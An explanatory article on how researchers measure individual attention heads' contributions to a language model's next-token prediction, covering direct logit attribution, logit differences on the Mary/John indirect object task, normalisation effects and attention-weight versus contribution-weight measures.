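# Which attention heads drive a language model's next-token prediction: measuring each head's contribution at the final position

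## How attention heads feed the prediction at the last token

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Most language models today are transformers, whose characteristic component is the attention head, which gathers information from earlier in the text and adds it to the model's computation at the current position. A small model has over a hundred heads and a large one has thousands. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what algorithms trained networks carry out, want to know which heads drive a particular prediction and how much each contributes. Their measurements all rely on the fact that a transformer assembles its prediction mostly by addition.

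An English speaker would complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019, usually favours "Mary" over "John" too, and researchers have studied how it does so more closely than almost any other behaviour of a language model.

### A running sum at every position

The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. "Mary" and "John" are one token each. It then converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and GPT-2 adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text. Each position keeps its own vector, and each layer of the network adds something to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of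 thousands in large ones. The residual stream does no processing itself, and a later layer can use an earlier layer's result only because that result is still in the sum.

Attention heads and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers both write to the residual stream. An MLP layer takes the vector at one position, multiplies it by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each of the resulting numbers, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result back at the same position. Only attention heads move information between positions.

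GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads followed by one MLP layer. Leaving constant bias terms aside, the vector at the end of the last layer is therefore a sum of 157 terms: the initial embedding, 144 head outputs and 12 MLP outputs. The sum is exact, which is what makes it possible to talk about one head's share at all. The terms are not independent of each other, though. A head in layer 9 computes its output from a vector that already contains everything layers 0 to 8 have added, so a change to an early term alters many of the later ones. (Layers and heads both count from 0, and 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9.)

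### What one head computes

The final position, T, holds the last token of the input, which is "to" in the example. At this position, an attention head uses one set of learned matrices to determine where to read from and another to determine what to write.

For the first, it multiplies the residual stream at T by one matrix to get a query vector, and the residual stream at every position j up to T by another to get key vectors. (Each layer normalises the stream before reading it, a detail that the formulas here leave out.) The dot product of the query with a key, divided by the square root of the vectors' length, gives that position a score. A softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights:

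a_j = exp(score_j) / Σ_i exp(score_i)

A head's attention weights each lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1, so each weight is a share of the total. Causal masking sets the weights on positions after the current one to 0.

For the second, the head multiplies the residual stream at each position by a value matrix, W_V, which yields a short value vector v_j, often of 64 or 128 numbers. It averages these vectors using the attention weights, and an output matrix, W_O, expands the average back to the full width of the stream. Since W_O is linear, it makes no difference whether it acts before or after the averaging, and the head output at the final position is

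h_T = Σ_j a_j · W_O v_j, summed over all positions j from 1 to T.

Textbooks usually describe a transformer layer as concatenating the averaged vectors of all its heads and multiplying the result by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that splitting this matrix into one block per head gives the same result, with each head adding its own vector to the stream independently of the other heads in the layer. Running a model this way would be slower, but anyone measuring individual heads needs this form.

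They also stress how separate the two halves of the formula are. Queries and keys determine the a_j, while the value and output matrices determine the W_O v_j. Suppose a head at "to" gives "Mary" a weight of 0.6. The head then adds 0.6 times W_O v_Mary to the stream, but the weight doesn't determine what that vector does. It might raise or lower the score of "Mary" as the next word, or carry some grammatical fact that affects the next word only after a later layer has processed it.

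### From the last vector to a probability

After the final layer, the model normalises the vector at position T. GPT-2 uses layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. Newer models such as Llama 2 drop the subtraction and divide by the root mean square instead (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). In both cases the divisor depends on all 157 terms together, a small complication that any attempt to credit a single head has to handle.

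The unembedding matrix comes next. It contains one vector for every token in the vocabulary, the token's unembedding direction, and the dot product of that direction with the normalised stream is the token's logit, written z. A second softmax converts logits to probabilities:

P(w) = exp(z_w) / Σ_v exp(z_v)

The denominator runs over the whole vocabulary, and it is the same for every token. Divide the probability of "Mary" by that of "John" and it cancels, which leaves exp(z_Mary − z_John). Taking logarithms,

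z_Mary − z_John = log P(Mary) − log P(John) = log [P(Mary) / P(John)].

So the logit difference equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. When the difference is 0, the model gives both names the same probability. When it is 1, "Mary" is about 2.7 times as likely as "John", and when it is 3.56, about 35 times as likely.

A single logit means little on its own, because adding 1 to every logit in the vocabulary changes no probability. A head that raises all logits equally would get credit without affecting the prediction. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give a more practical reason for using the difference between two logits. Some components raise the logits of both "Mary" and "John" because the next word should be a name. If the question is how the model picks the right name, this shared effect is irrelevant, and subtracting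 one logit from the other removes it. A head that adds 2 to both logits scores 2 on the logit of "Mary" and 0 on the difference.

Probabilities distort the size of a head's contribution because the effect of a given logit change depends on the starting probability. Raising one logit by 2, with the others unchanged, multiplies that token's odds by about 7.4. This raises a probability of 0.15% to about 1.1%, but a probability of 15% to about 57%, so the same head would look negligible in one sentence and decisive in another. The distortion is worse near certainty. In an example from *Forbidden Facts* (2023), a study of Llama 2, moving a token from 99% to 99.9999% takes a logit increase of 9.22, while the probability rises by less than one percentage point. Similarly, when a probability is already close to zero, lowering the logit further barely changes it. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards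 Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared the measures on several tasks and found that probability can overlook components that work against the right answer. They recommend the logit difference.

The logit difference can grow because the right answer's logit rose or because the wrong answer's fell, and crude damage to the model can cause the fall. If an experiment starts from a state in which the model strongly favours "John", almost any change that makes its output more random will lower the logit for "John" and appear to help "Mary". Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking each logit separately too. The researcher also has to choose the rival token. "John" is an obvious rival for "Mary", but plenty of ordinary text has no such pair, and a different rival can give the same head a different score.

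### The indirect object task

The Mary and John sentence comes from a task that Wang, Variengien and colleagues call indirect object identification in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). Two names appear in an opening clause, one is repeated as the subject of the main clause, and the sentence stops just before the indirect object, which should be the other name. The researchers generated such sentences from 15 templates, with either name coming first, and filled them with random places, objects and first names, all single tokens. Because these words vary at random across sentences, a model cannot do well merely by associating "Mary" with "store".

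Over 100,000 of these sentences, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 in favour of the right name, and it ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The mean probability of the right name was only 49%, because much of the remaining probability went to words other than the two names, such as "the" or "his", which can also follow "gave a drink to". The logit difference is designed to compare only the two names, so it doesn't measure how likely the model is to predict a name at all.

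A model could solve the task by finding the names, discarding whichever occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues argue that the model does something close to this, and one of their tests uses only its outputs. They inserted a sentence that mentions the right name again, such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names were duplicated. The mean logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model favoured the wrong name in 23.4% of cases. When the extra sentence repeated the wrong name instead, the difference rose slightly, to 3.64, and errors fell to 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the drop in performance. They did not fully work out what happens inside the model when both names are duplicated, but the results are what one would expect if it relies on spotting duplicates.

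GPT-2 small is an old and very small model. Wang and colleagues noted in 2022 that it was orders of magnitude smaller than the best systems of the time, and the gap has widened since. Researchers often use it to study attention heads because its heads are the best documented of any language model's, so they can check a new measurement method against earlier results. It is uncertain how well the findings carry over to other models. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, again only a few heads acted directly on the logits, but some of them did not attend to the names at all.

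### Earlier positions count only through later heads

A transformer computes a residual stream at every position and uses each one to predict the next token. It predicts the word after "to" from the stream at "to" alone, so the other positions' streams after the last layer don't affect that prediction.

This limits what a head can do at an earlier position. Suppose a head at the second "John" attends to the first "John" and records that the name has occurred before. It adds this output to the stream at the second "John", and MLP layers process it without moving it to another position. The information can reach "to" only if a head in a later layer, or a chain of such heads, reads it and writes the result at a later position. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small solves the task by moving information between positions in this way. No heads follow the last layer, so a last-layer head affects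 the prediction only through its output at the final position.

Each head runs at every position with the same matrices, so when we give a score for head 5.5, we need to specify whether it measures the head's output at the final position or its outputs at all positions. A head that contributes to the prediction only through its output at the second "John" will score close to zero if we measure only the final position, but may score highly if we measure all positions.

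### Where a head looks, what it writes, what changes without it

Even at the final position a head can influence the answer by more than one route. Ferrando and colleagues show this with a transformer of a single layer. Write x for the initial embedding at the final position, h for the attention output there and W_U for the unembedding matrix, and ignore normalisation:

logits = h·W_U + MLP(h + x)·W_U + x·W_U

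The attention output h contributes to the logits directly in the first term and indirectly, through the MLP layer, in the second. A deeper model has many more indirect routes, through every later MLP layer and every later head.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) takes three terms from the general theory of causation. The total effect of altering a head's output is the change in the prediction when everything after the head recomputes in response. The direct effect is the change when later components keep their original outputs, so the alteration reaches the logits without passing through them. The indirect effect is the change when the alteration reaches the logits only through later components. The direct and indirect effects would add up exactly to the total if there were no final normalisation, because the last vector is a sum of the head's output and everything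 else. The two effects can have opposite signs, in which case the total is smaller in magnitude than the larger of them. Usage varies a little between papers. Wang and colleagues, for example, count a route as direct if it avoids other attention heads, even if it passes through MLP layers.

How much a head at "to" matters for "Mary" can therefore mean three things. The first is which positions the head attends to, which the attention weights fully specify. The second is how far the head's output points along the unembedding direction of "Mary" and away from that of "John". With the final normalisation held fixed, this is the head's direct effect on the logit difference. The third is the total effect, which is what changes when someone alters the head's output and lets the rest of the network run. It depends on the later layers as much as on the head, and also on what replaces the original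 output.

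## Projecting a head's output onto the predicted token

A single dot product measures how far a head's output points towards "Mary" and away from "John". Researchers call this direct logit attribution (DLA). It needs one ordinary run of the model and changes nothing inside it, so it takes little compute even with thousands of heads. In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) use DLA on Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They look for heads through which a user's request adds more to the first word of the reply than a conflicting instruction in the system prompt does. They compute every score from the pass in which the model reads the prompt. The procedure they replace tests candidate heads one at a time, and even a small Llama model can have about a thousand heads.

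### One dot product per head

Write r for the residual stream at the final position after the last layer. It is a sum:

r = e + Σ h_i + Σ m_l + b

Here e is the initial embedding, h_i the output of head i and m_l the output of MLP layer l. The last term, b, collects the constant bias vectors that the attention layers add, which belong to no particular head. GPT-2 then applies its final layer normalisation:

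LN(r) = γ ⊙ (r − mean(r)) / S + β

S is the standard deviation of the entries of r, γ and β are learned vectors that stay the same for every input, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The logit of token y is the dot product of this result and u_y, the token's unembedding direction.

Most of the normalisation can be applied to each term of the sum separately. Subtracting the mean from r is the same as subtracting each term's own mean from that term, and multiplying r by γ is the same as multiplying each term by γ. The exception is the division by S, because S depends on all the terms together. Researchers therefore record the value of S from the run and treat it as a constant.

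The centring and the learned weights can then move into the unembedding direction. Multiply u_y by γ entry by entry, subtract the mean of the resulting entries, and call the new vector ũ_y. The logit becomes

z_y = ũ_y · r / S + u_y · β

and, writing out the sum,

z_y = (ũ_y · e + Σ ũ_y · h_i + Σ ũ_y · m_l + ũ_y · b) / S + u_y · β.

The DLA score of head i is ũ_y · h_i / S. The scores of the heads, the embedding, the MLP layers and the two bias terms add up exactly to the logit, because S is the number the model actually divided by on this input. The derivation is shorter with RMS normalisation, which has no mean subtraction and no β.

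TransformerLens, a widely used open-source interpretability library by Neel Nanda and Joseph Bloom, has an option called fold_ln that moves these learned parameters into the neighbouring weights.

Zeng and colleagues leave the normalisation out of their equations. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) also leave it out in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, where they look for the heads that retrieve facts from long texts. On a single prompt, dropping S doesn't change the ranking of the heads, because S divides every head's score by the same number. Across many prompts, dropping S gives more weight to prompts with a large final vector. Dropping γ is riskier because γ stretches some dimensions more than others, so leaving it out can change the order of the heads even on one prompt.

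DLA grew out of the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. The logit lens projects the whole running sum after each layer through the final unembedding to get the model's prediction at that point. DLA, which later papers usually credit to Elhage and colleagues, projects each term of the sum separately. If both use the same S, the change in a token's logit-lens score from one layer to the next equals the total DLA score of everything that layer added. Some papers use the two names interchangeably.

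### Which logit to project onto

The direction used in the dot product can change how the heads rank. The simplest choice is the unembedding direction of the correct token alone. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues, 2026) uses this direction to measure the contributions of whole layers in a two-layer transformer that learned to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string. When early training consisted mostly of copying the last symbol, the second attention layer contributed mainly to copying the first symbol and the second feed-forward layer to copying the last. When training mixed the two tasks evenly, the second attention layer contributed strongly to both.

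Centring removes whatever a head adds equally to every logit. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) subtract the average logit over the vocabulary, which is equivalent to subtracting the average unembedding direction from the correct token's direction. They measure heads on a million tokens of ordinary text, where most words have no obvious alternative like "John" to compare against, so a logit difference would be hard to define.

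With a logit difference, the direction is ũ_Mary − ũ_John, and β contributes only through the difference between the two unembedding directions. Three imaginary heads show how much the choice can matter:

| What the head does to the logits | "Mary" alone | "Mary", centred | "Mary" minus "John" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 2 to every token | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Adds 2 to every first name | 2 | about 2 | 0 |
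| Adds 1 to "Mary", subtracts 1 from "John" | 1 | about 1 | 2 |

The head in the last row has the lowest score on the single logit and the highest on the logit difference. The centred score of the head in the middle row stays near 2 because first names make up a small part of the vocabulary.

Projecting a head's output onto many tokens at once can also show what it promotes in general. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an eight-layer transformer to solve Sudoku, with one token for each way of placing a digit in a cell. Some middle-layer heads attend mostly to one row, column or box, or to a group of neighbouring boxes. Projecting their outputs onto the placement tokens showed that they lower the logits of digits already present in that region and raise the logits of the missing ones. A score for the correct placement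 alone would have given one number per head and would not have shown this pattern.

### A worked example

Take a model whose residual stream has four dimensions and which uses RMS normalisation with all learned weights equal to 1. The answer's unembedding direction minus the alternative's is (1, −1, 0, 0), so the logit difference is the first entry of the normalised vector minus the second. Two heads and everything else write the following at the final position:

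| Component | Output | First entry minus second | Divided by S = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | (5, −1, 1, 2) | 6 | 1.2 |
| Head B | (−2, 1, 1, 0) | −3 | −0.6 |
| The rest | (4, 1, 3, 3) | 3 | 0.6 |
| Sum | (7, 1, 5, 5) | 6 | 1.2 |

S is the square root of (49 + 1 + 25 + 25) / 4, which is 5. The three scores add up to 1.2, the model's logit difference. Head A raises this difference in favor of the answer, and head B lowers it by half as much.

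If we remove head B and keep S frozen at 5, the logit difference should rise by 0.6, to 1.8. But the model would divide by the root mean square of the remaining sum, (9, 0, 4, 5), which is about 5.52. The logit difference would then be 9 / 5.52, or about 1.63. Removing head B therefore raises the logit difference by only 0.43, so its DLA score overstates the effect by about 40%.

Head A's score happens to match the effect of removing it exactly. Removal leaves (2, 2, 4, 3), where the first two entries are equal, so the logit difference is 0 whatever the scale. The score for "the rest" gets the direction of the change wrong. Based on its score of 0.6, removing it should lower the difference from 1.2 to 0.6, but the remaining sum, (3, 0, 2, 2), is so short that S drops to about 2.06 and the difference rises to 1.46. A single head in a real model is a much smaller part of the sum, so reversals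 like this should be rarer.

### What the frozen scale hides

Rushing and Nanda derive the general formula for a head whose output reaches the logits only directly. If altering the head changes the scale from S to S′, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · z + (S/S′) · Δ

where z is the original logit and Δ is the change that the frozen scale predicts. The formula works for logit differences too. For head B, S/S′ is about 0.905, z is 1.2 and Δ is 0.6, which gives −0.11 + 0.54 = 0.43, as above.

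The first term in the formula rescales the whole logit, including the parts that come from other components, so a small change in S can matter. The logits of two tokens can differ by around 10, and if S/S′ is 1.02, that gap grows by 0.2. For comparison, Rushing and Nanda consider a head's score large when it exceeds 1. They found that zeroing the output of one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, could shrink the residual stream by around 5%, which would widen the same gap by about half a logit. Unlike in the example, removing a head usually shortens the stream, because heads tend to write in directions the stream already points in. The remaining logits then grow, which is one cause of self-repair.

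Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the error for every attention head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. They compared each head's DLA score with the change in the correct token's logit when they subtracted the head's output from the final residual stream and let the scale adjust. The two differed on average by 49% of the average size of the true change. (Baroni and colleagues reserve the term "direct effect" for the version with an adjusting scale, whereas Rushing and Nanda use it for the frozen one. The difference is easy to miss when comparing papers.)

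The 49% error is for a single logit. It comes from rescaling everything that remains, and a single logit includes amounts that all tokens share and that cancel in a logit difference. The figure therefore may not apply to the "Mary" minus "John" scores that most studies of the indirect object task report. It is also weak evidence about ranking, since scores can be wrong in size and still put the heads in roughly the right order.

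*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) gives some reason to trust the rankings that projections produce. It studies sentences in which GPT-2 small has to complete the end year of an event with a number later than the start year. To check its projections, the study also replaced a component's output only on the direct route to the logits, which let the scale adjust. For the most important neurons in one MLP layer, the two methods gave nearly identical patterns of promoted and suppressed years, and only the magnitudes differed. The paper says its results for attention heads can be reproduced in the same way. This is one narrow task, though, and projections could do worse on others.

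Freezing the scale completely hides the effect of a component that acts only by changing the scale. Suppose another head in the worked example wrote (0, 0, 5, 5). Its DLA score would be exactly 0. But the sum would become (7, 1, 10, 10), S would rise to 7.91, and the logit difference would fall from 1.2 to 0.76, making the model less sure of its answer.

Real models contain neurons that seem to do this. These neurons, called confidence neurons, are in the last MLP layer and have large output weights and a nearly uniform effect on all logits. Baroni and colleagues replaced the activations of three of them in GPT-2 medium with their averages, one neuron at a time, and the model's predictions got worse each time. In a version without layer normalisation, the same replacements had no effect. The experiment covered only neurons, but arithmetically a head could work the same way.

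### Models without layer normalisation

One way to eliminate the error is to remove the normalisation. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, replaced the division by S in GPT-2 small with division by a fixed number, the average of S over a few texts. This is more drastic than freezing S for DLA, which uses the value from the input being studied and leaves the prediction unchanged. Replacing every normalisation at once broke the model, so Heimersheim removed them one at a time and trained the model briefly after each removal. At first, he used separate constants for the opening token and for end-of-text tokens, where S tends to be much larger. The process took about 500 million tokens and two hours on one graphics processor.

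The resulting model had a loss (the average negative log-probability of the correct next token) of 3.000 on held-out web text, compared with 2.966 for a model given the same extra training with its normalisation intact. Heimersheim thought the gap was too large for a commercial model but small enough for a research model, and took the result as evidence that treating normalisation as linear probably doesn't hide important behaviour. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the model had to be retrained before it could work without normalisation.

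Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters, and added a training objective that kept S similar across positions. On text containing only characters found in the training data, losses were about 0.03 to 0.1 higher than those of the best comparable model with normalisation. In GPT-2 small, removing normalisation reduced the discrepancy between DLA and the true direct effect from 49% to 0%, as it must when every step from the residual stream to the logits is linear. Extra training alone did not reduce the discrepancy, which was 58% in a retrained model that kept its normalisation.

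These models differ from the originals, however, and all of them are overconfident. On unfiltered text, the largest had a median loss close to that of the original GPT-2 XL (1.09 against 1.01), but its mean loss was 130 against 2.4 because it was extremely overconfident on a handful of passages. A score that is exact for the altered model may therefore be wrong for the original. Baroni and colleagues say the internals are similar but advise caution when substituting one model for the other.

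*Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) describes two more ways to retrain GPT-2, one that removes all normalisation and one that removes every layer normalisation except the final one. The second version reaches losses in the same range as the models of Baroni and colleagues, but it would not improve DLA, because a head's direct route to the logits passes only through the final normalisation.

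### Complications in newer models

Many current models differ from GPT-2 in ways that affect the derivation. The most common and most benign difference is that several heads share one set of keys and values to save memory, as in Qwen3, Gemma 3 and OLMo 3.1. Gema and colleagues point out that each head still has its own queries and its own slice of the output matrix, so DLA can score each head separately once the shared value vectors have been copied to every head in the group. The scores within a group tend to correlate. Editing a shared value vector, however, alters every head that uses it, so the edit no longer isolates a single head. Gemma 3 also normalises the queries and keys inside each head, which changes the attention weights that DLA takes as given.

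A more serious problem arises if a model normalises the output of an attention layer before adding it to the residual stream. The layer then divides the sum of its head outputs by its own scale, s, and multiplies it by learned weights g. Head i therefore adds g ⊙ h_i / s to the stream, and the score has to use this vector instead of h_i. The division also makes each head's contribution depend on the other heads in the layer. If A and B were the only two heads in such a layer, s would be 2.06, the root mean square of their sum, (3, 0, 2, 2). Removing head B would raise s to 2.78, the root mean square of head A's output alone, and so shrink what head A adds by about a quarter. DLA now holds two scales fixed, and both can hide effects of removing a head.

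A model may also cap its logits, for instance by replacing each logit z with c · tanh(z/c), which keeps it between −c and c. The scores then add up to the logit before capping. With c = 30, logits of 20 and 16 become about 17.5 and 14.6, so the gap shrinks from 4 to about 2.8. Capping also undermines the usual reason for ignoring a head that raises all logits equally, because a uniform increase before the cap pushes high logits into the flatter part of the curve and narrows the gaps between them.

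### Why late heads score higher

DLA scores tend to be largest in the last third or so of a network. This may be partly because the heads there do more of the final work of choosing a word, but the measure would give them higher scores even if they didn't.

A head in layer 2 of GPT-2 small writes to a residual stream that nine more attention layers and ten MLP layers will read before the model makes its prediction. Its output may encode that a name has occurred twice, which is useful to a later head but doesn't point along any word's unembedding direction. A head in the last layer has only one MLP layer after it, so its output has to be close to a form the unembedding can use. Rushing and Nanda also cite earlier work which found that the length of the residual stream grows roughly exponentially from layer to layer. DLA divides every output by the same final scale, so an early head's output,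 which is usually shorter, gets a small score even if it points along the answer's unembedding direction.

Gema and colleagues found this lopsidedness in some models but not others. They scored each head by how much more it contributed to the answer from the relevant passage than from the rest of the text, then averaged the scores of heads that share keys and values. In Qwen3-8B, the ten highest-scoring groups were all between layers 29 and 34 of 36, while in Gemma-3-12B they ranged from the first layer to the last. Gema and colleagues warn that the Qwen result does not prove that retrieval happens only in late layers.

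One remedy is to replace the unembedding with a readout that accounts for what later layers usually do. The tuned lens, from Nora Belrose and colleagues, learns a matrix A_l and a bias vector b_l for each layer l. They are trained so that passing A_l x + b_l through the unembedding predicts the model's final output as closely as possible, where x is the residual stream at that layer. Gema and colleagues adapted this to single heads by projecting A_l h_i, instead of h_i, onto the answer's direction. Suppose an early head in the four-dimensional model writes (0, 0, 2, 0), which has a DLA score of 0. If the later layers generally copy the third entry into the first, a well-trained A_l will do the same, and the head's score before scaling will rise to 2.

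The tuned lens uses a separate matrix A_l for each layer, so the heads' scores no longer add up to the logit and can't show what fraction of the prediction each head supplied. A_l is also trained to predict the final output, so it can pick up any direction that tends to accompany a word, whether or not the later layers use that direction to produce it. A head's score therefore partly reflects correlations in the training text.

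On Gemma-3-27B, the largest Gemma model they tested, Gema and colleagues found that the high scores stayed in layers 35 to 60 of 62 after the correction, with only two early heads, both in layer 11, newly scoring high. This suggests that the concentration in late layers was not mainly an artefact of the direct projection, at least in that model. The corrected scores also weren't clearly better, since disabling just the few top-ranked heads did more damage when plain projection had chosen them. Because A_l is a matrix, it can't reproduce what an MLP layer does with a head's output. A head whose contribution becomes useful only after an MLP layer has transformed it can therefore score close to zero with either readout.

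## Attention weight and what the head writes

A head usually reads from many positions at once, and its DLA score lumps them together. Separating them is easy, because the head output is already a sum over source positions, h_T = Σ_j a_j · W_O v_j. The score is therefore a sum as well:

DLA = Σ_j a_j · p_j, where p_j = ũ · W_O v_j / S

Here a_j is the attention weight on position j. The projection p_j is what the head would add to the answer's logit, or to the logit difference, if it gave position j all of its attention. Attention weights are never negative, so the sign of p_j determines whether a position raises or lowers the logit.

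### A heavily attended token can contribute little

Suppose a head at the final position spreads its attention over three tokens:

| Source token | Attention weight | Projection p_j | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| B | 0.15 | 4 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.05 | −6 | −0.30 |
| Sum | 1.00 | | 0.38 |

Token A gets four fifths of the attention but contributes the least, while token C gets a twentieth and cancels half of what token B adds. A reader who saw only a plot of the attention weights would take A to be the reason for the prediction. The weights would rank the tokens correctly if all three had the same positive projection, but the architecture doesn't require projections to be equal.

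A token's contribution is its share of what the head wrote on this run. It doesn't predict what would happen if the token were missing from the text, because the attention weights have to sum to 1. If we set A's value vector to zero and leave the weights alone, the head's score falls by 0.08, from 0.38 to 0.30. If we instead stop the head from attending to A, the softmax redistributes A's 0.80 to the other two tokens, whose weights become 0.75 and 0.25. The score then rises to 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 6 = 1.50, about four times the original. A added little to the score directly, but its large weight left little attention for the other two tokens, which have much larger effects per unit of weight.

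### A position is more than its word

A value vector can carry information that earlier heads have moved to its position, so a contribution from that position does not necessarily come from the word there. For example, when a late head attends to the second "John", its output may depend more on the fact that the name is repeated than on the name itself.

Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, tried to trace the contributions back to the input words. In their example, two positions add 10 and 4 to the logit of "time". The word "upon" makes up half of the first position's vector and a quarter of the second's, so it gets credit for 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6. The fractions come from a method called ALTI, which treats each vector as a weighted average of the vectors one layer below. This simplifies a lot, because a real layer also transforms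 the vectors it mixes.

Ferrando and colleagues tested the scores on sentences in which one earlier word settles a grammatical choice, such as a singular noun that requires "has" rather than "have". In GPT-2 small, the per-source scores ranked the deciding word higher than gradient methods or deleting words did, with or without the tracing step. Tracing helped most when the deciding word was far from the verb. The test assumes that the model relies on the deciding word, which isn't guaranteed. The researchers dropped two sets of sentences because a model could have determined the grammatical number from "many" or "most" and ignored the noun.

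The sign of each contribution can show whether a token raised or lowered a logit, which attention weights cannot show. Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct prompts with two incompatible instructions, such as a system prompt asking for at least 10 sentences and a user asking for fewer than 5. For each instruction, Zeng added up its tokens' contributions to the logit of the first word of the reply, across all heads and layers. The two totals had opposite signs in 25.61% of conflicts between system and user, and in 16.42% of conflicts where the prompt presented the instructions as the views of a majority and a minority. Zeng calls this conflict detection, but the totals show only that the two instructions pushed one token's logit in opposite directions. This could happen without the model representing the instructions as contradictory.

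### The argument over attention as explanation

Researchers were arguing about how to interpret attention weights before most of them studied individual heads in language models. The best-known exchange was about recurrent networks, an older architecture that processes text one word at a time.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, gradients and the change in output after deleting the word, and found that the weights were frequently uncorrelated with them. To test whether different weights would have led to a different prediction, they shuffled the weights, and they also searched for weights as far as possible from the originals that left the prediction almost unchanged. They often found such weights. They argue that if completely different weights go with the same prediction, it is hard to maintain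 that the original weights explained it.

The three-token example shows why this happens so easily. Weights of 0.16, 0.54 and 0.30 also give a score of 0.38, although token A has lost most of its attention and C has six times as much as before. Several weights can be adjusted to match a single total, and a longer text offers far more ways to do this than three tokens do.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the freedom is partly artificial. A trained model computes its weights from the text with fixed parameters. Jain and Wallace had cut the weights loose from those parameters and searched for a new set on every example, so their alternatives needn't be weights that any trained model would produce. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own:

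- replacing the learned weights with uniform ones
- measuring how much the weights vary between training runs with different random seeds
- putting a trained model's frozen weights into a simpler diagnostic model
- training a whole model to attend differently while making the same predictions

The adversarial weights did poorly in the diagnostic model, which implies that the learned weights held information about the task that the adversarial ones lacked. AIhub's *explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020), a first-person account of the work, adds that the result varied with the task and dataset, and cautions against any general answer.

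Both papers can be right. Learned weights can carry information about which words matter for a task, and a single weight can still be a bad measure of how much a word contributed to a particular prediction. The second point is the relevant one for transformer heads, and the reply doesn't refute it. Regardless of how the model arrived at a weight of 0.80, the contribution also depends on p_j, which the weight doesn't include.

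### Adding the value vectors back

In 2020, Kobayashi and colleagues proposed multiplying each attention weight by the length of the vector it scales, a_j · ‖W_O v_j‖. This product is small in the common case where a head attends heavily to a token but adds almost nothing from it to the output. But length ignores direction, so the measure can't distinguish tokens that push the output in opposite directions, and two long vectors that cancel each other both count as important.

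Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, add the direction. Write o for the output and ṽ_j for W_O v_j. The contribution weight of position j is

c_j = ⟨o, a_j ṽ_j⟩ / ‖o‖² = a_j · (‖ṽ_j‖ / ‖o‖) · cos(o, ṽ_j)

The three factors in a token's contribution weight are its attention weight, the length of its value vector relative to the output o, and the alignment between that vector and o. A token whose vector points against o gets a negative contribution weight. The contribution weights sum to 1 over positions when o is the output of a single head, and over heads and positions together when o is the combined output of all heads in the layer.

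In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine between a value vector and the layer's output averages about 0.012, so a vector's length is a very poor guide to whether it adds to the output or subtracts from it. When the first token of each text is excluded, attention weights alone account for 45% of the variance in contribution weights. Multiplying them by relative length raises this to 58%, and multiplying them by the cosine instead raises it to 83%. Since the contribution weight is by definition the product of the three factors, these percentages only show which factors vary most, not that the measure is right.

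Cunningham and Cirone tested the measures by removing tokens. They scored each token by its average contribution at all later positions, then set the value vectors of the highest-scoring tokens to zero in every layer. A good measure should pick tokens whose removal makes the model much worse at predicting the text. They also removed the lowest-scoring tokens, which should do little harm. They ran the test on school mathematics problems with four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Mistral, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek). In all four, contribution weights beat raw attention at every removal rate. They also beat attention multiplied by vector length, with or without dividing by the length of the output. Adding the cosine brought the largest single improvement. Results on educational web text were similar, except over one range of removal rates for DeepSeek. On multiple-choice and other question-answering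 tasks, Llama kept its normal accuracy with more tokens removed when the tokens were chosen by contribution weight.

The main test does not allow the removal of attention sinks, which are tokens, mostly the first in the text, that heads attend to heavily although they carry no information about the content. When the experiment allowed their removal, deleting the tokens with the most attention made the models collapse immediately, while deleting those with the highest contribution weights degraded them gradually. Cunningham and Cirone take this as evidence that attention weights wrongly rank sinks as important. However, the test treats greater damage as the sign of a better measure, and by that criterion attention weights performed better. Which measure is the better guide depends on whether the goal is to identify meaningful words or anything the model relies on.

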